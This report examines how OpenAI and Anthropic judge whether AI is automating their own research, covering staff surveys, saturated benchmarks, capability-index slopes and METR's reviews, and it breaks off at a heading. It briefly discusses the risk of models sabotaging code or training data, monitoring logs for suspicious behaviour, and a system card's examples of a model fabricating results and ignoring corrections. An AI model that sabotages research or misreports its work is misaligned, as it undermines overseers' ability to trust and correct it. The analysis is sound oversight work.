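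The September report bases this claim on researchers using agents more, giving them a wider range of work and getting better results, rather than on a particular test or success rate. For example, posts fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams saw fewer people at their office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did.

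This supports the claim that agents had become useful assistants, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that last several days. Extending October's curve to 24 hours of work, or three working days, gives a success rate of about 18%. That satisfies a definition that only requires a system to be able to do some such tasks. A company would probably expect an intern to succeed more often on a three-day project, though it would also expect to help along the way. The claim would be easier to test if OpenAI had stated a minimum success rate and how much help was allowed.

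The goal of an automated intern is also lower than the High threshold, which compares a model's impact with that of a mid-career engineer. OpenAI could therefore claim to have met the goal in September without having placed GPT-6 Astra at High.

### Spending and agent working time

The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents grew fourfold between mid-August and October, measured at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers:

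| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Willison (2026) noticed that median spending in the September report's chart climbed steeply from late July. His best guess was that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more to run, part of the increase came from higher prices rather than more work.

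Agents are also working more. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, they did 5.7 such workdays for each researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. These figures measure how much agents work, including work that fails. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure does not mean that agents could replace that many researchers.

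### What researchers would give up

For the November report, 101 members of OpenAI's research organisation also said what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

These answers imply a rough productivity uplift. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). This matches the uplift from the hypothetical assistant described earlier, though that depends on how much time the researcher in that example spends checking.

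The answers can also give an estimate of how much agents speed up AI research as a whole. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 40% of the staff would reduce the speed of research to 76%, and losing 30% of the computing power would reduce it to 85%. If agents exactly make up for these losses, they speed up research by a factor of 1.3 or 1.2 respectively. The two estimates agree if the formula's exponent for labour is 0.41 instead of 0.55, which is within the range Greenblatt finds plausible. The speed-up is then about 1.23.

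Researchers may overestimate how much they depend on agents, as programmers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them. The researchers may also have been thinking of how disruptive it would be to suddenly lose colleagues or tools, which would matter less over a longer period.

### Comparing the evidence with the thresholds

One question in the November report is worded much like the High threshold. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have the latest internal model or a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. According to Infobae, 27 chose the latest model. If the 28 were a random sample, we could infer with 95% confidence that at least 82% of researchers would make the same choice.

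This is good evidence that OpenAI had reached the High threshold, and the company's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with this. But the question measures researchers' preferences rather than output, and a researcher may prefer an agent because it answers immediately and works all night, even if an engineer would contribute more over a year. A small trial that gave some researchers an engineer and others the latest model would test the threshold more directly, though it would be expensive.

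The evidence is much further from Critical. OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If every point represented the same amount of progress, a fivefold speed-up on Epoch's rate would be 70 points a year. The two versions of the index may not be fully comparable, but that could hardly explain the gap between 16.4 and 70. The increase to 16.4 also doesn't show that AI caused the extra progress, since OpenAI's computing power grew too.

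Evidence about whether a model is a superhuman research scientist comes mainly from interviews. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, said people came up with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

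These accounts depend on memory and on how researchers share credit. But they cover the choice of ideas, which the four system-card tests don't measure, and they changed between two models released less than three months apart. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. OpenAI could use such interviews as an early sign of movement towards Critical if it repeated them for every major model and checked the answers against records of who proposed each idea.

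## Anthropic's AI research threshold, from task scores to the rate of progress

Anthropic at first based its AI research threshold partly on whether a model could replace a junior employee. By early 2026, its tests could no longer show that a new model was below that level. The company turned to staff surveys, then rewrote the threshold to depend on how fast AI is improving.

### Replacing a junior researcher

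Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels (Anthropic, 2026). A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It reaches the higher level when it can dramatically speed up effective scaling, which means growth in training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

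Both levels were in force under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage rather than theft, because a model that does a researcher's job can change the company's code and training data. If a model crossed this level, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

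The policy required an argument that each model was far enough below the threshold. It did not name the tests that would decide this, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

### The training-speed test

At first, the argument relied on automated rule-out tests. An agent worked on an engineering problem from AI research, a program scored the result, and Anthropic compared the score with what a skilled person could achieve in a set number of hours. A junior researcher can do a day's engineering, so a model that couldn't do that much was not ready to take over the job.

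In one test, an agent has to speed up code that trains a small language model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models made it about three times as fast in May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and about 52 times as fast in April 2026, the month it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

The first result helped rule out that the model had reached the threshold, because it was below what a person could do in a day. The second is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's comparison with people covers only a fourfold speed-up, which takes a person four to eight hours, or two to four hours per doubling. At that rate, a 52-fold speed-up, or 5.7 doublings, would take 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are usually harder, so the true figure could be much higher. Even so, several days of excellent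 work on one program with a clear score is only a small part of a junior researcher's job.

Scores on the test can still rise, since there is no obvious limit to how fast the code can run. But the test is saturated as a way to rule out AI R&D-4, because Anthropic can't tell from a score above 4 whether the model is safely below that threshold. Harder tasks delayed this problem only briefly. Mythos Preview passed two of the three tasks in the suite that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

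### Asking the staff

As the tests saturated, Anthropic relied more on its employees' opinions. Its rule for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was that the model was below AI R&D-4 if most of the surveyed employees thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

Ryan Greenblatt objected that a model could satisfy this rule and still have a good chance of being over the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of the employees thought the model could do the job, that would be a lot of evidence that it could. Ruling out the threshold requires confidence that the model lacks the ability, which a majority vote alone doesn't provide.

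Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can do a junior researcher's job. If it can, each employee has a 50% chance of noticing and saying so. If it can't, each has a 5% chance of wrongly saying that it can. Now suppose four of 16 employees say yes. That result is about 4.5 times as likely if the model can do the job as if it can't, so the chance that it can rises from 10% to about 33%. The rule would still clear the model by 12 votes to 4. This calculation treats the answers as independent, but colleagues who discuss a model will often make the same mistake.

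Greenblatt agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but mostly for other reasons, including METR's time horizons and the assumption that the model wasn't a big leap from earlier ones. He recommended that Anthropic publish the exact questions, survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and lower the share of yes answers it would accept. He also wanted harder tasks that would take people a week or two, which would have restored some independent evidence.

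In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which was whether the model could serve as a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. L4 is Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all of them had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

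Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or on reflection thought the model less capable. These explanations may well be true, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied danger, so it could correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates by any of the other 11 who had misread the question.

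The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs on whether the stricter ASL-4 safeguards were due, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It also admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. The same day, it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, keeping a promise it had made at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write one for every later model that was clearly more capable. This was a sensible response to an unreliable test, because Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without first having to prove that the model had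 crossed it.

### Two years of progress in one

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the test of whether a model can replace a junior researcher. The new threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. For AI research, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

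Anthropic then revised the definition twice in just over four months:

| Policy version | In force from | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March 2025 | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research (AI R&D-4) |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI's overall capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
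| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or progress has doubled, probably because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

The change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) matters because, by Greenblatt's estimates, researchers would have to become about 5.3 times as productive to double the pace of progress. A company that read the threshold as doubling researchers' productivity would therefore reach it much sooner than one that read it as doubling the pace of progress.

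Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out each condition in more detail. Models would have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the rate of progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as high as both of the following:

- the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI
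- the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help

It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.

Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate prevents a false alarm. Suppose an index of AI capabilities rose by 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, then by 16 points a year because companies bought far more chips. Progress would already have doubled relative to 2018–2024, without any help from AI. With the faster period as the baseline, progress would have to reach 32 points a year to count as doubled.

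Under the July revision, the threshold also isn't reached if AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to 8 points a year because good ideas were becoming harder to find, but AI tools keep it at 16. AI is then doubling the rate of progress, but the rate is no higher than before, so the threshold isn't reached. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate may simply continue. This is fair as far as runaway self-improvement goes, but the steady rate would then depend on AI systems doing research that people used to do and understand, which is a danger even if progress never accelerates. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

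#### Consequences of crossing the threshold

The threshold now describes a much more capable model than AI R&D-4 did, since replacing a whole research staff is harder than replacing its most junior members. Anthropic partly compensates for this by covering sabotage in a separate row of its policy, which applies to AI systems with enough access and ability to do lasting damage. It also publishes a Risk Report on this and other dangers every three to six months, whether or not a model has reached the research threshold.

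If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have finished several security research projects, to log all critical AI development, and to use AI to check the logs for suspicious behaviour. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make this kind of argument, it would delay development until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, the policy allows a pause but doesn't require one.

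### METR's verdict on the February report

Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, it couldn't automate research as a whole.

In its review, published in May 2026, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Besides criticising the survey's wording and size, METR objected that a model that can't replace researchers could still greatly speed up progress. For example, AI systems could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. The new threshold was about the rate of progress,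 so even a correct answer to the survey's question about replacing researchers would have left it partly untested.

METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before they automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was likely but noted that the report did not compare the fields to support it.

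METR based its judgment that the risk was low mostly on other evidence. It had measured Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. That record of public use is good evidence, but a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model, and would never have it for a model used only internally.

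Anthropic responded by sharing more evidence and agreeing to a correction. Its report had stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees it had contacted never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to make this clear in the public report, so it published a second version of its review that dropped this objection and a minor one but kept the rest.

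METR recommended that the survey offer an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%, or let employees give any percentage. It also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. Anthropic could supplement the survey by publishing trends in algorithmic efficiency and in its spending on AI research. METR was able to criticise the report freely in this case, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but the company had the right to veto publication. METR wants to limit such rights to removing sensitive information.

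### Turning benchmark scores into a rate

A threshold about the rate of progress needs a measure that doesn't saturate as quickly as a single test. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. Each benchmark in the ECI has a difficulty, *D*, and each model has an ability, *C*. A formula relates them to the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

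The slope *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The statistical method finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 170. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% on the first and 12% on the second. A model with an ability of 165 should score 82% and 38%. As models approach 100% on the easier benchmark, the harder one increasingly determines the estimate. By an ability of 200, the expected scores are 99% and 95%, and a few faulty questions could move the estimate by many points. The index therefore postpones saturation only if someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

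Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic may also work harder on the abilities its internal benchmarks cover, which could make its models look better on the AECI than on the public index.

To estimate acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones, then divides the new slope by the old. A ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast, but this equals twice as much progress only if each point on the index represents an equally large step. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase,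 because yearly gains multiply.

The result depends heavily on where the second line begins. In the following invented example, the index used to rise by 15 points a year:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | 150 |
| B | Month 4 | 155 |
| C | Month 6 | 160 |

A line fitted from model A onwards rises by about 19 points a year, a ratio of 1.3. A line from model B onwards rises by 30 points a year, a ratio of 2, which would reach the threshold. Different release dates would also change the ratio, without making the models any better or worse. If the company had released model C a month later, the ratio from model B onwards would be only 1.3, and if it had released C a month earlier, the ratio would be 4.

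### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend. In the model's system card, the company calculated the change in slope in two ways:

| Start of the new trend | Earlier slope, points a year | New slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

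The first ratio is just under 2, and the second is more than twice as large. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart. A rate of 67.4 points a year adds about 11 points in two months, a gain that would have taken nearly nine months at the earlier rate.

Since the slopes alone couldn't show whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, the decision depended on what had caused the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the advances came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. The company called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details of the research were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but readers of the system card can't check the most important step in the argument for themselves.

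Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, which suggests that the jump was not the start of a steady acceleration. But the result is only weak evidence about how much Mythos Preview helps with research, since Anthropic must have done much of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview was available.

#### From a fourfold gain to a multiplier below two

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of 130 answers was about fourfold. The company considered this estimate uncertain because it came from an informal Slack poll that anyone could join. The poll's fixed set of answers and its example of a 1.25 gain may also have influenced responses.

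Anthropic said that even a true fourfold gain in productivity would not have reached the threshold, because experiments also need computing power. The company estimated that AI was multiplying the overall rate of progress by less than two, and that doubling that rate would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold. Greenblatt's estimate is very different. By his formula, a fourfold gain multiplies the speed of research by about 2.1 and the speed of all AI progress by about 1.75.

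If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply an exponent of ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold productivity gain would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much progress faster researchers can make with the same computing power, and it greatly affects when Anthropic would expect to reach its threshold. With Greenblatt's numbers, the company would need a productivity gain of about 5.3 times, only a third more than the fourfold gain its staff reported. But he thought the true gain was far below fourfold, so he didn't conclude that Anthropic was close to the threshold.

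Later system cards combined the index with examples of what models did badly. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes five shortcomings relative to human researchers. Anthropic labels two fabrication and three ignoring a correction, and in two cases the model also skipped an easy check of its work. These examples show why a company would hesitate to let the model do research unsupervised, but not how often the errors happen or whether a researcher who caught most of them could still work much faster with the model.

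### The August report

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic described one of them, called only Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and did not plan to release it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company estimated that its models were speeding up AI development but had not doubled the pace. It was less confident of this than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

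Keeping Model 2 internal protects the public from misuse, but it does little to reduce the risk from automated research, because that risk arises when Anthropic's own researchers use the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a newer test, CoBench, in which the model has to find the root cause of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that its staff had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and judged that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

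| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Unlike the survey, this test has a stated level, 85%, that outsiders can compare with the scores. Model 2 scored 22 points below it, nearly three times the gap between Mythos Preview and Model 2. But that level is a judgement, not a measurement of what research staff can do, and diagnosing a known problem doesn't test whether a model can decide what to study.

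The way Anthropic selected the problems could also exaggerate improvement over Mythos Preview. Suppose two equally good models each reliably solve 40 of 100 problems, 30 of them the same, and have an even chance on each of the rest. If Anthropic removes the 40 problems that the first model reliably solves, that model averages 50% on the remaining 60, while the second averages 58% because it still reliably solves ten of them. The selection alone creates this eight-point difference, which is as large as the difference between Mythos Preview and Model 2. The effect may be smaller in practice, since Mythos 5 could have benefited in the same way and still scored lower than Mythos Preview.

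The improvement looked smaller on the AECI, where Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress at the usual rate. Mowshowitz suspects that this figure is too low because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't try to improve many general skills. If so, a general index could miss the kind of specialised research model that the threshold is about.

He also reports that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say Claude could potentially replace junior employees within several months, a sign that it may have been approaching the old threshold, AI R&D-4. Those statements would have been central to a decision under that threshold, but under the new policy Anthropic could answer that models still couldn't replace its whole research staff, especially its senior researchers.

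The August report also looked at other fields, which partly addresses METR's complaint about the February report, but it had little evidence. For robotics, Anthropic relied on one interviewee, who estimated that AI had sped up research by 10%. In biotechnology, physical bottlenecks still limited the effect of language models.

#### How much warning a doubling gives

Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as an early warning. The danger it considers most important is an increase in effective scale of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. The policy uses a ninefold increase as its example of a normal year's progress. At that rate, a thousandfold increase is equivalent to about 3.1 normal years of progress, and a ten-billionfold increase to about 10.5. The lower end of the danger range is therefore only about one and a half times the pace that triggers the warning.

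Whether this leaves enough time depends on how quickly the pace rises from two to three times normal, which nobody has measured. Anthropic would also need time to detect the change, because doubling the normal pace of 15 points a year adds only 2.5 points in two months, less than a single unusual model such as Mythos Preview can add. It would probably have to see several models before it could be confident that the trend had changed. The policy suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but version 3.4 doesn't set any.

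Mowshowitz is more worried about whether companies will keep to their thresholds. He expects Anthropic or another leading developer to reword a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous but is technically below the threshold. This could lead to sensible decisions, but it removes much of the benefit of stating a threshold in advance, because outsiders can't know what a company will do when a model reaches it.

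### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published another measure, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude runs the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure could be too high if the models overestimate Claude's contribution. The company could check this by having people rate a random sample of it.

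The index relates more closely to the threshold about replacing research staff than to the one about the rate of progress. If Claude took over 26% of researchers' previous work, and supervising it took no time, people could complete the old workload about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain would be smaller if supervision took much time, or if the 26% included work that nobody would have done without AI, as was the case for many of the tasks METR studied in its own staff's records.

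The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported in June, before the index appeared, that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. By the time of the August report, Opus 4.8 was reviewing proposed code changes, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer did most of the reviews. Having a model review code can speed up research, but fewer people then see code that might contain sabotage or a serious mistake.

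With a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, the odds of Claude leading a given piece of work grew at least 35-fold. If the odds grew as much again over the next six months, the share would reach about 92% by February 2027. Two measurements are far too few for a forecast, and the remaining work is probably harder to hand over. But at that rate, the index could go from a quarter to nearly all of the work in the span of two or three Risk Reports, so it could serve as an early warning only if Anthropic updated it more often than it publishes those reports.

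## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Outsiders couldn't check this, because most of the evidence was inside the company. METR spent 11 weeks examining that evidence, from 12 August to 29 October, and published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the change is due to AI. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its threshold for AI research.

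METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Each further improvement tends to be harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so METR had thought a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

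### Access and its terms

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and records of how efficient its algorithms had become. According to a list that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also had access to staff numbers, the names of employees credited with particular advances, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics agreed in advance. The most sensitive topics were off limits, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant.

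Two Anthropic employees met METR often, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help must have prevented many misunderstandings, but it also means the company METR was assessing taught it how to interpret some of the data.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by criticising a company, but it depends on companies for access to their models.

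Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended much on the missing material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. It was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How much faster the models are improving

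METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as 23 months used to, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the interval.

The interval includes 2, the ratio on which Anthropic's threshold depends. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution centered on 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. So the measurement is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but it isn't precise enough to establish whether the pace has doubled.

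The result is close to Anthropic's published ratio of 1.86, which the company calculated in April for a trend starting with Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depended heavily on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's estimate includes another half year of models, so one unusual release has less influence on it.

The choice of starting date still matters. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a line that gets about twice as steep around October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) An analyst who picks the sharpest bend in a chart and measures the change in slope from there will tend to overstate the change, because chance also produces bends. A fair test would correct for choosing the date this way, or fix the date for a reason unrelated to the scores.

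METR also gave a wider range based on its own judgement. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The lower end of this range falls below the statistical interval, which accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the chance that the index itself is misleading.

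### Models the public has not seen

Published estimates of the acceleration rose through the autumn. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

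Three of these models matter most. Anthropic called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in its dealings with METR. It finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

An invented example shows how such models change the slope. An index used to rise by 15 points a year and stood at 150 in October 2025. Ten months later, the company's best released model scores 171. That is a rise of 25 points a year, or 1.7 times the old rate. Two months after that, the company finishes training an internal model that scores 178.5. The index has now risen by 28.5 points in a year, or 1.9 times the old rate.

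Including internal models is right when measuring how fast a company is progressing, because its researchers use those models long before the public does. But the comparison is fair only if the analyst dates every model in the same way. If released models are dated by their release, and the company in the example normally takes two months to release a finished model, the internal model belongs at month 14. The rise is then about 24 points a year, and the ratio drops to 1.6. Including internal models in the recent period but not the earlier one would create a similar bias.

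Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the later internal models rule out a single step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. With only the public models, he writes, someone could still argue for that explanation.

### The case that AI is the main cause

A faster rate of progress doesn't show what caused it. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it says this number is very uncertain. The published part of its argument has five steps:

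1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025.
2. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.
3. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but they can't explain why it has lasted.
4. Anthropic's researchers use AI heavily, and what they report is consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.
5. AI is therefore the most likely cause of most of the acceleration today.

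#### The earlier rate may have been unusually low

METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been slower than normal for reasons specific to the company. If the old rate was 20% below normal, the acceleration relative to a normal rate is 1.9 × 0.8, or about 1.5. Recovery from a slow start could then be mistaken for acceleration caused by AI.

In April, Anthropic estimated that its earlier rate of improvement was about 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from any company have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. This rough comparison doesn't suggest that Anthropic started from a very slow rate, though the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

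#### The index covers tasks that are easy to score

The AECI consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. This matters for the threshold because Anthropic said in April that its doubling refers to AI's overall capabilities. If models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on easily scored work and no faster on everything else, and the two counted equally, the overall ratio would be 1.45.

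METR's November update reported poor results on tasks that call for judgement, which gives some reason to expect such a gap. But METR also saw evidence that the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact, so the index could either overstate or understate that impact.

#### Computing power

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may still have grown at a steady rate. If it had tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, the added compute would have contributed to progress in both periods but couldn't explain why progress was faster in the second.

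This is the firmest step in the argument, since METR had the company's own compute figures and the comparison is fairly simple, but it applies only to training. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and Greenblatt's formula gives those chips almost as much weight as labour in setting the speed of research. A company that suddenly had far more of them could find better algorithms faster without any help from AI, so the argument also needs evidence that the supply of these chips didn't start growing faster.

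#### Causes other than AI

METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Rodriguez gives a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a big research breakthrough as examples, and says METR discounts them as the main cause today because the acceleration has lasted too long.

That reasoning works well against a breakthrough that produces a one-time gain, because the longer the faster rate continues, the less a single gain can explain it. Suppose a new training method adds 13.5 points to an index all at once, and the index otherwise keeps rising by 15 points a year. In the first year it rises by 28.5 points, 1.9 times the old rate. Over two years it rises by 43.5 points, an average of about 1.5 times the old rate.

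It works less well against causes that don't wear off. A company that doubles its research staff keeps the extra people, and a new line of research can produce further gains for several years. METR would have to exclude these causes by showing that they were too small to explain the acceleration. METR could check this because it had staff numbers and records of who was responsible for which advances, but readers can't check it themselves.

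#### What researchers say about AI's help

METR says interviews and surveys at Anthropic are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

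METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because employees answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. Even if every answer were accurate, the polls would leave the rate of progress uncertain. By Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold gain would make progress about 2.9 times as fast. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the rate would take roughly a fortyfold gain, and on that basis a twelvefold gain would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

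The rise from sixfold to twelvefold may be more useful than either number, since similar people answered similar questions each time. But staff who have heard that a new model is much better may give higher answers for that reason alone.

Employees also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research entirely on its own, though METR saw some signs that AI's independent work would soon play a larger role. This fits the evidence from OpenAI, where researchers relied heavily on agents but still credited people with most of the core ideas behind its models.

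#### What 80% amounts to

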